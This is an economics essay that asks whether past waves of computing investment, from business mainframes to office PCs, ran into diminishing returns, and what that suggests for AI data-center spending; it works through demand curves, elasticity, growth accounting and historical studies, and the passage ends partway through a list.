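# Diminishing returns in computing investment: earlier waves of computing and what they suggest for AI

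## What diminishing returns to computing means and how it is measured

Diminishing returns means that as someone adds more of one input, each additional unit adds less than the one before, even if the total benefit still rises. For example, the tenth bag of fertilizer does less for a field than the first. Since the 1960s, people have repeatedly said the same of computers. Businesses and households bought them in waves, starting with mainframes (large central machines that a whole firm shared), then personal computers, then everything that came with the internet. According to this argument, each wave served its best uses first, and then each added dollar brought a smaller return. People are now making the same argument about the data centers that companies are building for artificial intelligence.

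In *Does the 'New Economy' Measure up to the Great Inventions*, the Northwestern University economist Robert J. Gordon (2000) argued that computers worked reliably from the beginning, delivered their main benefits early and soon ran into diminishing returns, so their greatest contributions probably lay in the past. He wrote that his current computer had a hundred times the memory of the one he bought in 1983 and ran sixty times as fast, but he could not type or think any faster. He argued that the real revolution in word processing came when people no longer had to retype a page to fix a line, and he could not see what the newest version had added beyond being easier for beginners.

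This is fairly persuasive about word processing, but its implications for computing as a whole are much less clear, partly because "computers stopped paying" can describe four different situations.

### Four kinds of disappointment

An insurance company that has put its billing on a computer may then use the machine for internal sales reports, which are worth less than billing but still worth the cost. The value of the last unit of computing has fallen, even though nothing has gone wrong.

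If an insurer already runs all its billing on computers, as its rivals do, another machine for billing would add almost nothing. This saturation applies only to billing, and the same machine might be very valuable for a job that nobody has thought of yet.

Excess capacity is also different from diminishing returns. Suppose the insurer bought ten machines to handle many new policies that never came. Six machines sit idle because the forecast was wrong, but the four in use may still earn a good return.

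Investors can also lose money on computing, getting back less than they paid for the equipment, even when it does its job very well. Hitt and Brynjolfsson (1994), in *The Three Faces of IT Value*, studied 367 large firms between 1988 and 1992. They found that computers had raised productivity and created substantial value for consumers, but they found no measurable improvement in profits or shareholder returns. They considered these findings consistent. Any firm can buy the same computers as its rivals, so competition pushes prices down and customers get the gain. A firm keeps the gain only if something, such as a patent or economies of scale, keeps competitors out.

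Computer manufacturers can also fail to capture the social gains from their machines. *Measuring the Spillovers from Technical Advance* (Bresnahan, 1986) estimated that these uncaptured gains were very large in banking, finance and insurance. Conversely, Gordon pointed out that a firm's return on a computer can exceed the economy's return when the computer helps the firm take customers from a competitor.

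### The demand curve for computing

A demand curve ranks possible purchases from most to least valuable. Firms fund the best uses first, as Hitt and Brynjolfsson put it, and keep buying until the last unit creates no more value than it costs.

Some invented numbers help. Say the insurer has five possible jobs for a computer, each needing one unit of computing. Billing is worth $100 to it, claims records $60, fraud checks $30, sales reports $12 and an office newsletter $6. At a price of $50 a unit, the insurer buys two units. It spends $100, gets $160 of value and is $60 better off. That $60 is its consumer surplus: what a buyer would have been willing to pay above what it did pay. (The term covers firms as well as households.)

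Now the price drops to $10. The insurer buys four units for $40 and gets $202 of value, a surplus of $162. Of the $102 increase in surplus, $80 comes from paying less for the two jobs it was already doing and $22 comes from the two new ones.

The last unit of computing used to be worth $60 and is now worth $12, a fall of 80 percent. Gordon described this decline as the supply curve of computer power sliding down a fixed demand curve. The return on the last dollar spent, however, has not changed. At the old price, $50 bought $60 of value, and at the new price, $10 buys $12, so the last dollar brings in $1.20 in both cases.

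So a low marginal value does not by itself show waste. Waste would mean paying $10 for the newsletter, which is worth $6. Showing waste requires evidence that the last purchases were worth less than they cost, not just that they were worth less than the early ones.

A better version of the diminishing returns argument is that the next price cut brings a smaller gain than the last. If the price falls by another 80 percent, from $10 to $2, the insurer's surplus rises by only $36, compared with $102 from the previous 80 percent cut, because the insurer has fewer valuable uses left for the machine.

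A new use can make another unit of computing worth buying even if the price stays the same. Suppose the insurer works out how to sell policies over a network, a job worth $80. At the unchanged price of $10, it buys one more unit and gains $70. Economists call this a rightward shift of the demand curve, meaning that buyers want more computing at every price. A fall in price, by contrast, moves buyers along the existing curve to less valuable uses they already knew about. Gordon compared new uses of computing to supermarkets and superhighways, which made the automobile worth more than it had been when people first bought one.

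Erik Brynjolfsson's 1996 paper *The Contribution of Information Technology to Consumer Welfare* estimated the surplus by measuring the area under the demand curve. It put the net value of information technology spending in the United States at $50 billion to $70 billion in 1987, with consumers' benefits about three times the cost. Greenwood and Kopecky's *Measuring the Welfare Gain from Personal Computers* estimated that households' personal computers produced a gain of 2 to 3 percent of consumption expenditure.

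These large estimates rest on the assumption that we can infer what computers were worth from what people were willing to pay for them. Attewell, in *Information Technology and the Productivity Paradox*, objected to Bresnahan's estimate on this ground. Buying a complex new technology can be a "jump in the dark", in which the buyer pays for hoped-for benefits, and the method excludes by assumption the possibility that an industry spends heavily and gets nothing. I think anyone who uses these estimates should grant the objection in full. They give the size of the gain if buyers knew what they were doing, but they cannot be used to test whether buyers did.

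### Price elasticity and total spending

Whether cheaper computing leads people to spend more on it or less depends on the price elasticity of demand, the percentage change in quantity bought when the price changes by one percent. The elasticity is negative, since people buy more when prices fall, so take its size and call it *e*. If *e* stays constant along the curve, a change in price multiplies the quantity by the price ratio raised to the power −*e*. Spending is price times quantity, so:

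new spending ÷ old spending = (new price ÷ old price)^(1 − *e*)

Here is what happens when the price falls to a tenth of its old level, for four invented elasticities.

| Size of elasticity | Quantity bought | Total spending |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.2 times as much | 0.32 times as much |
| 1 | 10 times as much | unchanged |
| 1.5 | 32 times as much | 3.2 times as much |
| 2 | 100 times as much | 10 times as much |

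In every row, the last unit of computing is worth a tenth of what it was. In the top row, the sellers' revenue has fallen by two thirds, which could ruin them, while their customers use three times as much computing and pay less in total.

The elasticity also determines whether further price cuts are worth more or less than earlier ones. When a price falls by one percent, buyers save about one percent of what they were spending. Each halving of the price is therefore worth more in dollars than the one before if spending grows as prices fall, which happens when the elasticity is above one, and less if spending shrinks. Gordon's own estimates for computers fell over time but were all above one, which counts against the pessimists' view.

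Estimating an elasticity is harder than using one, because purchases can rise for reasons other than a lower price. Suppose the price halves and purchases triple. Demand may be very responsive to price, with an elasticity of about 1.6. Or the elasticity may be one, in which case the price cut alone would have doubled purchases and a new use raised them by another 50%. Data on prices and quantities alone cannot show which explanation is right.

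### Growth accounting

The demand curve takes buyers' judgment on trust. Growth accounting starts from output instead, and divides the growth of labor productivity (output per hour worked) among its sources:

growth in output per hour = capital's share of income × growth in capital per hour + labor's share of income × growth in labor quality + growth in total factor productivity

The first term is capital deepening, an increase in equipment per hour worked. Labor quality covers changes in the skills and experience of the workforce. Total factor productivity is the output growth that more capital and labor do not explain. The Bureau of Labor Statistics release *Total factor productivity, 2025* (2026) put US labor productivity growth in private nonfarm business at 2.2 percent in 2025. Capital deepening contributed 0.9 percentage points, labor quality 0.4 and total factor productivity 0.8, which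 do not sum exactly to 2.2 because of rounding.

Measuring the contribution of computers requires separating them from other capital. If computers earn 1 percent of all income and the stock of computers per hour worked grows by 30 percent a year, they add 0.01 × 30, or about 0.3 percentage points, to annual productivity growth. The contribution is modest despite the fast growth in the stock because computers earn only a small share of income.

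Oliner and Sichel (2000), in *The Resurgence of Growth in the Late 1990s*, used this arithmetic to explain why computers had seemed to add so little to growth for so long. In the early 1990s the stock of computer hardware grew by about 17 percent a year and earned 1.4 percent of income. Multiplying the two gives a contribution to annual output growth of roughly a quarter of a percentage point. They concluded that this had seemed puzzling only because people's expectations were unrealistic.

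A shrinking contribution to growth does not establish diminishing returns either. In the US Bureau of Economic Analysis accounts (BEA, 2026), computer hardware contributed 0.13 percentage points a year to economic growth between 1997 and 2021 and 0.04 points between 2021 and 2024. Software's contribution rose from 0.19 to 0.29 points over the same periods. Hardware's contribution can fall because firms add machines more slowly or because a smaller share of income goes to hardware. In either case, the fall does not show how much an additional machine would have produced.

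### What a computer must earn to break even

Company accounts don't show the share of income that computers earn, so economists calculate it from the user cost of capital. This is the yearly cost of holding an asset, made up of interest, wear and loss of market value. For personal computers in 1997, Oliner and Sichel added a net return of 4 percent, depreciation of about 30 percent and 34 percent for the fall in computer prices to get a gross return of 68 percent. At that rate, if all the computers in the economy were worth 1.5 percent of a year's income, they would earn about 1 percent of income, the share in the example above.

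A $1,000 computer had to bring in $680 in a year to do as well as any other investment. Of that, $640 covered the value the machine lost as it aged and replacements got cheaper. A warehouse that loses 3 percent of its value a year would need a gross return of only 7 percent to do as well.

Studies of what computers earn are easy to misread, because a gross return means little until we know how fast the equipment loses its value. Hitt and Brynjolfsson cited earlier work on large firms that found gross returns above 60 percent on the last dollar of computer spending. In their own data, the return stayed clearly positive after they subtracted capital costs of as much as 34 percent a year. But against a user cost of 68 percent, a gross return of 60 percent is a loss. The figures cover different years and different mixes of machines, so we can't simply subtract one from the other.

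The user cost also limits what growth accounting can show. Oliner and Sichel assumed, as the standard method requires, that computers earned the same net return as other capital. If computers earned more, the excess would appear in total factor productivity, and if firms wasted money on them, total factor productivity would be lower. This residual also includes measurement error, as BEA notes. So the method can estimate how much computers would have added if firms had invested sensibly, but it can't show whether they did.

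### Technologies that need other spending first

A general purpose technology is one that most of the economy uses, that keeps improving and that prompts further inventions. Electricity is the usual example. Buying such a technology is often easier than making the complementary investment it needs to pay off, meaning spending on reorganization, training, software and data. According to *The AI Buildout and the Economy* (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026), capabilities typically improve and costs fall first, then firms adopt and invest, and productivity rises across the economy only later. Making one task 10 percent faster may not help a firm much if the bottleneck is somewhere else.

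Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2018) explain in *The Productivity J-Curve* how this spending distorts productivity statistics. If the insurer's staff spend a year redesigning how they handle claims, their hours count as an input. The new procedure is a valuable asset, but national accounts often miss it, so the firm seems to use more labor that year without producing anything extra, and its measured productivity is too low. In later years the procedure yields output, and because the accounts never recorded it as capital, measured productivity growth is too high. After correcting for such hidden assets, Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimate that the level of US total factor productivity was 11.3 percent above the official measure at the end of 2004 and 15.9 percent above it at the end of 2017.

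Economists disagree about how much the adjustment matters. Oliner and Sichel compared several estimates of what computer hardware added to growth in the late 1990s. Karl Whelan's was the highest, at more than 0.8 percentage points a year. Michael Kiley's was negative because he counted the disruption of installing new machines against their output. Oliner and Sichel thought this went too far because it implied that support and training costs would drop sharply once the buying boom ended, even though mature computer systems also need constant care.

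Disappointing returns to computing may instead be delayed returns. The economic historian Paul David argued in 1990 that the benefits of computers were late, as those of electric motors had been: factories had the motors by the turn of the century but saw the big productivity gains only in the 1920s. Gordon replied that early electric motors were expensive and worked badly, whereas computers worked from the start, and that banks, airlines and insurers had been using them since the 1960s and 1970s. His second point seems stronger, because firms can take years to adapt to a machine that works from the start, but delay is a less convincing explanation after three decades. Weak productivity growth in the early years of a technology fits both accounts, but only David's predicts that growth will later accelerate.

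## Business mainframes, 1951 to the late 1970s

In 1951 the US Census Bureau received the first Univac, one of the earliest computers that a customer could buy. General Electric was the first private company to buy one, and by 1954 it was using the machine to produce its payroll. In a *Harvard Business Review* article that year, the company said the computer could pay for itself by spending two hours a day on the pay of just 5,000 employees, and that any other work it did would be profit. Haigh (2001), in *The Chromium-Plated Tabulator*, calls the article shameless self-promotion, but many buyers made the same calculation.

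### Why payroll came first

Payroll was easy to computerize partly because the rules for calculating wages were already exact. Clerks had followed them for years, and many large companies had long used punched-card machines for part of the job. The consulting firm McKinsey & Company gave two more reasons accounting was easy to computerize in *Unlocking the Computer's Profit Potential* (1968). First, a company could estimate the savings by counting the clerks it would no longer have to pay. Second, a single executive, such as the head of accounting, could oversee both how the new system was built and how it was used each day, so few people elsewhere had to change how they worked.

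Companies ordered the first business computers when hardly anyone had seen these savings. By February 1955 IBM had orders for 99 of its large business computers, almost none of which were doing useful work yet. A typical installation with one large computer cost about $2 million. According to Haigh, salesmen and enthusiasts promised that the computer would save a fortune on clerks and that its spare hours would transform how managers made decisions. Yearly shipments of computer hardware rose from about $10 million to $250 million in the first four years of business computing. Yet Haigh found little evidence that companies that waited until 1960 suffered for it. The early buyers were making what Attewell called a jump in the dark, so their purchases are poor evidence of what computers returned.

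A decade later, companies had much more experience. In April 1965 the publisher McGraw-Hill released a survey of 800 large US companies, only 20 percent of which had no computer of their own. Myers (1965), in *The Impact of EDP on Management Organization and Managerial Work*, gives the share of companies that reported each use. (EDP stands for electronic data processing, the usual name for business computing at the time.)

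| Use | Share of companies |
|---|---|
| Accounting | 99% |
| Inventory control | 74% |
| Production planning and control | 58% |
| Scientific and engineering work | 47% |
| Business forecasting | 33% |
| PERT (a method of scheduling large projects) | 25% |

Myers took this ranking as the order in which companies had adopted each use. He may well be right, but a survey from a single date can't confirm it, since some uses may rank low only because fewer companies needed them. The survey also counted a company under a use if it had at least one application of that kind, so 99 percent of companies could report accounting programs and still have plenty of accounting left to computerize.

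Inventory control could also save labor, although it required more of people outside the accounting department. Myers describes a manufacturer's parts division with 25 depots that began moving its stock records to a central computer in 1960. This change and a later centralization of accounting cut 460 jobs in the field and added 210 at the home office. The system worked only if the depots sent in correct figures, but during one count a worker called out "two thousand one" and a colleague wrote down 20001.

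### McKinsey's study of 36 companies

McKinsey's consultants studied 36 major companies in 13 industries and concluded that the computer had more than paid its way as a "super-clerk". Thirty of the companies had finished converting their routine administrative and accounting work to computers, or were so close that they expected only minor savings from the rest. Newer projects were much harder to justify. The president of a large consumer goods company asked how he could keep defending major computer spending when he couldn't show a dollar saved from the last three applications.

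McKinsey called this "the familiar phenomenon of diminishing returns", then added that companies had barely begun to tap the computer's real profit potential. The two claims are compatible because companies had nearly finished the clerical work and were still spending much of their effort on refining it. They had made little use of computers in production, distribution and sales, where the consultants thought there was far more money to save.

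Spending on computers was nevertheless rising quickly. US businesses put 3.3% of their spending on new plant and equipment into computers and related hardware in 1963, and 6.3% in 1967, when each dollar bought at least 50% more computing capacity. Manufacturers' shipments to US customers tripled over those years, from $1.3 billion to $3.9 billion. These figures imply that the price of a unit of computing fell by about a third while the quantity sold rose about 4.5 times. If the lower price alone had caused this increase, the elasticity of demand would have been about 3.7, which is very high. Much of the growth probably came from companies that were buying their first computer or had found new uses for computers.

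These companies spent about 35% of their computing budgets on equipment, 30% on wages for the staff who ran it, 15% on keeping existing programs up to date and 20% on developing new ones. Managers could change only the spending on new programs at short notice. This helps explain how costs could keep rising after the big savings had stopped. Every new program needed people to run and maintain it for as long as the company used it, so even a report that few people wanted cost money every year.

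McKinsey blamed the way companies chose their projects. Managers had left the choice to computer specialists, who mostly considered technical feasibility, meaning whether the available machines and staff could do the job. McKinsey wanted companies to consider economic feasibility (whether a project would return more than it cost to develop) and operational feasibility (whether managers would use the system once it worked) as well.

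In 1967, the president of a German chemical company considered a proposal for a screen beside his desk that would show sales, stock levels, labor costs and almost anything else in the computer's files. The technology was ready, but he turned the proposal down. He said he already had all the routine data he could handle and cared more about what would happen in five years than about what had happened yesterday. At a machinery maker in the American Midwest, the computer staff wanted to double the memory of a machine that was running less than two shifts a day, five days a week. They also wanted to use the computer to chase late payments, a job retired salesmen did by phone or in person. The sales vice president firmly opposed the change, so it had little chance of working however good the program was.

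McKinsey's best evidence of untapped potential came from a maker of heavy construction equipment. Over 12 years this company had built programs that combined sales forecasts from 31 countries, planned production at 13 plants and tracked about 2,000 engineering changes a month. The annual cost of parts made obsolete by these changes fell from as much as $1.5 million to about $500,000. Its managers also credited the computers with cutting direct labor by 2 percent, which was worth about $2 million a year, or 5 percent of profit before tax.

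A case like this shows that large gains were possible, but not that they were common. McKinsey gave no rate of return for the 36 companies as a group. It counted a company as "more successful" if it ranked in the upper half of the sample, so half the companies would have been "less successful" even if all had done well. McKinsey also sold advice to top managers, which gave it an interest in concluding that computers would earn much more if top managers took charge. Its finding about clerical work seems more reliable, because a company can fairly easily tell how much of its bookkeeping people still do by hand.

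### Other doubts about the returns

At about the same time, the management writer Peter Drucker argued in McKinsey Quarterly's *The manager and the moron* that companies were using the computer as a very expensive clerk and that, as far as he could tell, nobody had yet "saved a penny that way". He gave no figures. McKinsey reported that for most large organizations, going back to punched cards was unthinkable. This suggests that the systems were worth running once built, though perhaps not that they had repaid the cost of building them. Drucker didn't think computing was near its limit, and he expected much more from using computers to control manufacturing, inventory and deliveries.

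In 1969 *Fortune* reported that after buying or leasing some 60,000 computers in fifteen years, businessmen were "less and less able to state with assurance" that it was all worth it. Five years later the trade magazine *Infosystems* called data processing the biggest ripoff of the previous two decades. *From Computer Operators to Operating Systems* (Ensmenger, 2009) quotes both as signs of the hidden costs of business computing. Both are good evidence of the mood, but neither passage measures returns.

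In *End of the beginning*, published by the accounting firm Touche Ross, Ditri and Wood (1969) called the computer revolution a fizzle. They repeated a consulting group's claim that two out of three installations had been disappointments, without naming the group or explaining what counted as a disappointment. They too blamed managers. At one company, the head of computing could spend millions of dollars a year without approval, while the executive in charge of distribution had to ask a committee about routine purchases.

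Poor management was only part of the problem. The Council of Europe's *Evolution of the American Computer Industry* (1968) said that routine jobs such as billing had paid off "measurably and handsomely", but that the payoff from more sophisticated tasks was harder both to achieve and to measure. A company can see the saving from laying off ten clerks in its accounts, but it may earn just as much from better sales forecasts and have no figure to show for it. Measured returns could therefore have fallen faster than actual returns as companies moved from billing to forecasting.

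### Nolan's stages of growth

In 1973 Richard Nolan, a professor at Harvard, predicted that growth in companies' computing budgets would soon slow. *Evolution and organizational information systems* (King and Kraemer, 1984) traces how he arrived at this prediction and later revised it. Nolan plotted the computing budgets of three firms and saw an S-shaped curve, with growth that was slow, then fast, then slow again. He treated the bends in the curve as boundaries between four stages.

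In the initiation stage, a firm brings in a computer for basic needs and hardly plans its use. In the contagion stage, enthusiastic departments all want programs, and costs rise quickly until top management becomes alarmed. In the control stage, managers centralize computing, set priorities and charge departments for what they use, often so strictly that they block worthwhile projects. In the last stage, integration, managers loosen the controls and choose projects by comparing costs with benefits. Nolan thought no organization had reached integration yet, but he expected that some soon would and that their computing costs would then grow more slowly.

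Nolan expected new investments to bring greater marginal benefits during the integration stage, because managers would have learned to choose better projects, so his is not a theory of diminishing returns. A company's budget can level off because it rejects more weak projects, as well as because it has run out of good ones. Strassmann (1976), writing in the trade magazine *Datamation*, attributed the flattening of computer budgets almost equally to a shortage of projects that companies could justify and to stricter control of money over the previous five years, although he gave no data for this split.

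Lucas and Sutton (1977), in *The stage hypothesis and the s-curve*, tested the S-curve on the data processing budgets of California counties and found that the budgets did not support it. According to King and Kraemer, spending there tended to grow in a straight line. Lucas and Sutton rejected the use of budgets to identify stages of computing, but not the idea that computing develops in stages. County governments have no competitors and are funded by taxes, so firms might behave differently, though Nolan had based the curve on only three firms.

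Nolan's forecast that computing costs would level off also failed, and in 1979 he acknowledged that they had kept growing rapidly. He attributed this to new technologies and to what companies had learned about using them. He now described six stages, with a new burst of growth as companies turned to managing their data, and predicted that this growth would slow in two to five years. King and Kraemer objected that he had changed his premises to fit a new conclusion. They also doubted that a budget could stand in for everything Nolan used it to represent, including a firm's strategy, its environment and how much it had learned. In their study of 56 cities in ten countries, the cities with the most "mature" policies for managing computing had the most trouble with it. That result is weaker evidence than it seems, because a city might adopt strict policies in response to trouble.

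Their complaint about rewritten premises also applies to optimists. Someone who answers every slowdown by predicting another S-curve can't be proved wrong unless they specify in advance what will start it and when. Nolan deserves some credit because in 1974 he and Cyrus Gibson had named database software as a likely source of new growth. But he published no data from the later studies he said supported the expanded model.

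### What companies did next

When Myers was writing in 1965, only a few companies had large integrated systems that recorded events as they happened and responded at once. One was SABRE, American Airlines' reservation system. By 1968, according to McKinsey, nearly all the major airlines had their own versions. These systems saved clerical labor, but they also gave airlines another reason to buy more computing, because an agent in one city could sell a seat without worrying that an agent elsewhere had just sold it.

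Barclays opened a cash machine in north London in 1967, and during the 1970s banks began connecting such machines to their central computers so that customers could withdraw money when the branch was closed. Banks could do this only because they had already put their customers' accounts on computers. One consumer goods company in McKinsey's study had a system, developed from a program for taking orders and sending bills, that let its marketing staff analyze three years of sales by region, type of store and packaging. In both cases, the new use relied on records from routine work that had stopped producing new savings.

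Databases took this further by letting many programs share the same records. Minicomputers, which were smaller and cheaper than mainframes, brought in new buyers. Strassmann noted that an organization with no experience of computing could now go straight to advanced uses by buying ready-made programs from a service company or a minicomputer supplier. Small firms could also send their work to a service bureau, which processed data for a fee. According to the Council of Europe document, the United States had about 800 bureaus in 1968, with combined revenue of more than $650 million, growing by about 40 percent a year. Large companies could therefore be close to saturation in billing while smaller ones were only starting to computerize it.

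Spending does not appear to have stalled. The same document put US spending on general-purpose computer systems at about $8 billion a year in 1968 and forecast more than $18 billion by 1972. Strassmann estimated that US offices spent $26 billion on data processing in 1973. These estimates may not cover the same costs, and part of the increase was inflation, but neither seems likely to account for a threefold rise in five years. Together with Nolan's admission in 1979, the estimates are strong evidence that business demand for computing did not level off once the clerical work was done.

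Some promised uses never came about. In the 1960s, enthusiasts wanted a "total management information system" that would inform every decision in a company from one central store of data. McKinsey doubted that such systems would ever exist. Haigh, in a separate history of the idea, writes that people gradually gave up the grand definitions "in the face of experience".

Users remained unhappy with much of the computing they got. The Butler Cox Foundation's *Management Conference Transcript* (1979) records the British consultant Tony Gunton telling computing managers that data processing faced "a crisis of disappointed expectations". In his firm's survey, users complained that the service was hopeless and that they were paying too much, but said they expected to keep using more of it. Gunton thought they failed to see its value because the computer department seemed remote. Their plans suggest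 that they found additional computing useful, though a department spending its employer's money may want more of a service that isn't worth the cost.

### Which uses ran out

By 1968, most large companies could no longer find big new savings by computerizing routine bookkeeping, though the systems they had already built continued to save labor every year. Younger or fast-growing companies might have computerized their bookkeeping only recently, or not yet. EDP Analyzer (1979) describes M/A-COM, a communications equipment maker growing by 25 to 30 percent a year, which had followed "the classical route" from finance into manufacturing and was now struggling to integrate its systems.

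Companies still had much to gain from using computers for production and inventory control. Most large companies had some program for each by 1965, but McKinsey's examples suggest that the larger gains came only after years of work and with the cooperation of factory managers.

Ordinary office work was the largest remaining area. Strassmann estimated that US offices spent $373 billion on labor in 1973, about 14 times what they spent on data processing. He added that companies rarely had more than $6,000 of equipment per office worker, compared with about $25,000 per factory worker and $50,000 per farm worker. From this he concluded that office automation was "far from a saturation level". That doesn't quite follow, because a tractor may be a better investment than another office machine, and the low figure for offices could mean that useful office machines did not exist yet.

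Strassmann had some evidence from tests at several sites that word processors produced better financial results than almost any data processing project he had seen recently. He warned that success would be hard to achieve because secretaries and their bosses would have to change their habits. Unlike payroll programs, which had taken over clerks' calculations, word processors were meant to help people with work they would still be doing themselves. The psychologist Thomas Landauer later described this kind of help as a separate and much less successful phase of computing.

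## Personal computers and office work, 1980 to 1995

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow reviewed a book about American manufacturing for the *New York Times*. The book argued that programmable automation had revolutionized factories, but denied any need to show that it had sped up productivity growth. Solow's review, *We'd Better Watch Out*, calls this a cop-out. He attributed it to an embarrassment everyone shared, that what felt like a technological revolution had come with slower productivity growth everywhere, including Japan. "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics," he wrote. Economists call this Solow's paradox and apply it to computers in general, although he was discussing factories.

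### The slowdown behind the remark

Output per hour in US businesses outside farming grew by 2.8 percent a year from 1947 to 1973, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Average annual rate of change of productivity growth*. The rate then fell to 1.2 percent for the rest of the 1970s. It recovered only slightly, to 1.4 percent in the 1980s and 1.5 percent in the early 1990s.

Output per hour doubles in about 25 years if it grows 2.8 percent a year, and in about 50 years if it grows 1.4 percent. Total factor productivity slowed even more sharply, from growth of 1.9 percent a year between 1948 and 1973 to 0.2 percent a year after that, according to Jack Triplett's *The Solow Productivity Paradox* (1998). Later revisions to the data have not removed the slowdown. The current series in FRED's *Private Nonfarm Business Sector* (2025) implies that labor productivity grew only about 1.5 percent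 a year between 1987 and 1995.

The slowdown began in 1973, years before personal computers reached most offices, so they can't have caused it. The economist Zvi Griliches, whom Triplett quotes, called it "a problem, but not a computer problem". The puzzle is why growth stayed slow while businesses bought so many computers. In one sample cited by The New York Review of Books, the share of businesses investing in computers rose from about 40 percent in 1977 to more than 80 percent by the 1990s. In 1990, according to Attewell, US businesses spent about $61 billion on hardware, $18 billion on software and $75 billion on data processing and computer services.

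Computers added little to growth partly because they made up a small share of all capital, at most about 2 percent by the estimates Triplett reviewed. Researchers who assumed that computers earned unusually high returns still estimated that they added only 0.3 or 0.4 percentage points to growth each year, up from about 0.2. Labor productivity growth had fallen by about 1.4 points, more than computers could have offset even with those returns.

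Poor measurement may explain some of the rest. More than 70 percent of private computer investment went into trade, finance, insurance, real estate and other services, where output is hard to measure. In Triplett's example, a cash machine withdrawal cost a bank about half as much as a withdrawal from a teller, but customers made about twice as many withdrawals, for smaller amounts, so the bank saved little. Customers gained convenience, but they usually paid nothing for it, so it did not count as output. But Triplett doubted that such errors could explain the slowdown, because growth fell abruptly in 1973 and measurement would have had to become much worse at the same time.

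### Landauer's two phases of computing

The psychologist Thomas Landauer argued more bluntly that computers were not much good at most of what offices by then used them for. His book *The Trouble with Computers* (1995) divided business computing into two phases, according to a review by P. N. Edwards quoted in *ironies of the productivity claim* (McCarty, 2004). From about 1960 to 1972, companies automated routine work. From 1973 they used computers mainly for decision support, which means helping people organize and process information. For example, a spreadsheet can help a sales manager organize sales figures, but the manager still has to decide what to do.

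Automation had worked well in some industries. Telecommunications companies, for example, raised their output per hour by nearly 7 percent a year from 1973 to 1983, according to Gibbs's *Taking Computers to Task* (1997). Landauer attributed this to their many routine tasks, which could be automated. These gains came after 1972, so his argument depends more on the kind of work than on the date. Attewell describes a study of 40 industries by Paul Osterman that is consistent with this. Between 1972 and 1978, each 10 percent increase in an industry's stock of computers was associated with a 1.8 percent fall in clerical employment, after adjusting for changes in output and wages.

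Stephen Roach, the chief economist at Morgan Stanley, also thought that the payoff had come mostly from routine transactions, such as clearing checks and processing orders. He told Gibbs that gains in sales, management and professional work had been disappointing. In the 1970s Strassmann had argued that offices were far from saturation because office workers had so little equipment. Roach found that by 1983 companies had as much high-tech capital per information worker as manufacturers had basic industrial capital per production worker. Yet he estimated that white-collar productivity was no higher in 1987 than in the mid-1960s.

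A personal computer cost far more to run than to buy. The research firm Gartner Group estimated that an office PC cost a company about $13,000 a year, of which only $1,000 was for the machine itself. Technical support cost $3,510, network connections and standard programs $1,730, and network technicians $1,170. The remaining $5,590 was the cost of "futzing", the time employees wasted on their computers instead of working. In a separate survey of 6,000 people, office workers futzed for an average of 5.1 hours a week. They spent a fifth of that time waiting for programs to run or for help to arrive. These figures may exaggerate the loss, since people can also waste time without a computer, and the survey counted double-checking printouts as futzing.

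Larger projects often failed outright. Gibbs reports another estimate that companies canceled or rejected 31 percent of the computer systems they built for their employees. Strassmann blamed computers for some of the growth in hospital administration. In 1968, US hospitals had 435,000 administrative staff for 1.4 million patients at a time. By 1992, they had 1.2 million administrative staff for 853,000 patients. These patient counts leave out people who were treated and went home the same day, which weakens the comparison.

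Landauer thought the country would have done better to put the trillions it spent on office and store computers into bonds. "People like computers because they like toys," he says in The Spokesman-Review's *Pcs Deliver Only Marginal Increase In Productivity* (1995). He blamed designers who neglected the people using their software, not a lack of good uses for computers in offices, and he expected computers to improve work eventually. There was some evidence that better design could help. After American Express redesigned the screens its staff used for bank authorizations, the time per task reportedly fell from 17 minutes to four.

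Such improvements were hard to find, though. Researchers presented at least 83 new interfaces at a conference in 1997, but they had compared only nine of them with the way people already worked. Three of the nine made the work significantly faster, and four brought no gain.

### Bakos's criticism of the evidence

Bakos (1996) reviewed Landauer's book in *Information Technology Spending and Economic Productivity*. He agreed that computers could be much better but said this did not mean they were unproductive. A machine that wastes five hours of someone's week may still save ten. Bakos called many of Landauer's examples entertaining and often insightful, such as a mail-order company that sent 15 items in 15 separate shipments, but he did not accept them as economic evidence.

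Bakos also objected to Landauer's statistics. Landauer cited Roach, who had compared trends in spending and productivity without a model of what else affected them. Because computers were such a small part of all capital, changes in oil prices, exports or monetary policy could easily have hidden their effect. Landauer also cited a study by Loveman that found no positive return on computers, but it covered only 20 firms between 1978 and 1983, so its estimates were very imprecise. Landauer knew of a much larger study by Erik Brynjolfsson and Lorin Hitt that found high returns, but dismissed it as one positive result among many negative ones. Bakos was right to object, because a small, imprecise study that finds no effect should not cancel out a larger one that does.

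Bakos was more sympathetic to Strassmann's finding that firms' computer spending had no clear connection with their financial results, but he thought the likely reason was that competition had forced firms to pass the gains on to customers. He also expected competition to drive out firms that kept making bad investments. That is less convincing, because if nearly every firm in an industry makes the same mistake, no rival can drive them out.

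Bresnahan estimated what computers were worth to banking in 1972, then projected the figure to 1986 by adjusting for the fall in computer prices. Bakos agreed with Landauer that the projection grossly exaggerated the gain because it ignored diminishing returns, with each additional purchase worth less than the one before. Bakos still considered the original estimate valid.

Landauer's side had better evidence than the anecdotes. Attewell describes a study by Ernst Berndt and Catherine Morrison of 20 manufacturing industries from 1976 to 1986, which found that more investment in information technology was associated with lower labor productivity. Output is easier to measure in manufacturing than in banking, so measurement error is a less likely explanation for this result. But the result is a correlation, and industries already struggling may have bought more computers to catch up.

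### Gordon's argument about fixed human time

Gordon's explanation applies even to well-designed software. By the official index, the price of computer hardware fell by 19.4 percent a year between 1961 and 1999, so people used much more computing power. But they still had the same number of hours in a day, and most office software does nothing until someone uses it. People put computers to their most valuable uses first, so the extra power went to less and less valuable ones.

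A simple formula shows why a faster machine soon stops helping. Suppose a task takes *h* minutes of a person's attention and *c* minutes of waiting for the computer. With a machine *s* times as fast, the task takes

time = *h* + *c* ÷ *s*

If a memo takes 50 minutes of thinking and typing plus 10 minutes of waiting for the computer, doubling the computer's speed saves 5 minutes. Doubling it again saves 2.5 minutes, and a third doubling saves 1.25. A faster computer can't get the memo done in less than 50 minutes unless it also reduces the time spent thinking and typing.

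Word processing did reduce the human part at first, by ending repeated retyping. Gordon sketched a curve that related its value to the speed of the machine, and marked four stages on it:

- a memory typewriter, which eliminated much of the retyping
- a slow early PC running the program WordPerfect 4.2
- a faster PC running WordPerfect 6.0, which showed a page on the screen as it would look in print
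- a PC running Windows 98 and the latest version of Microsoft Word

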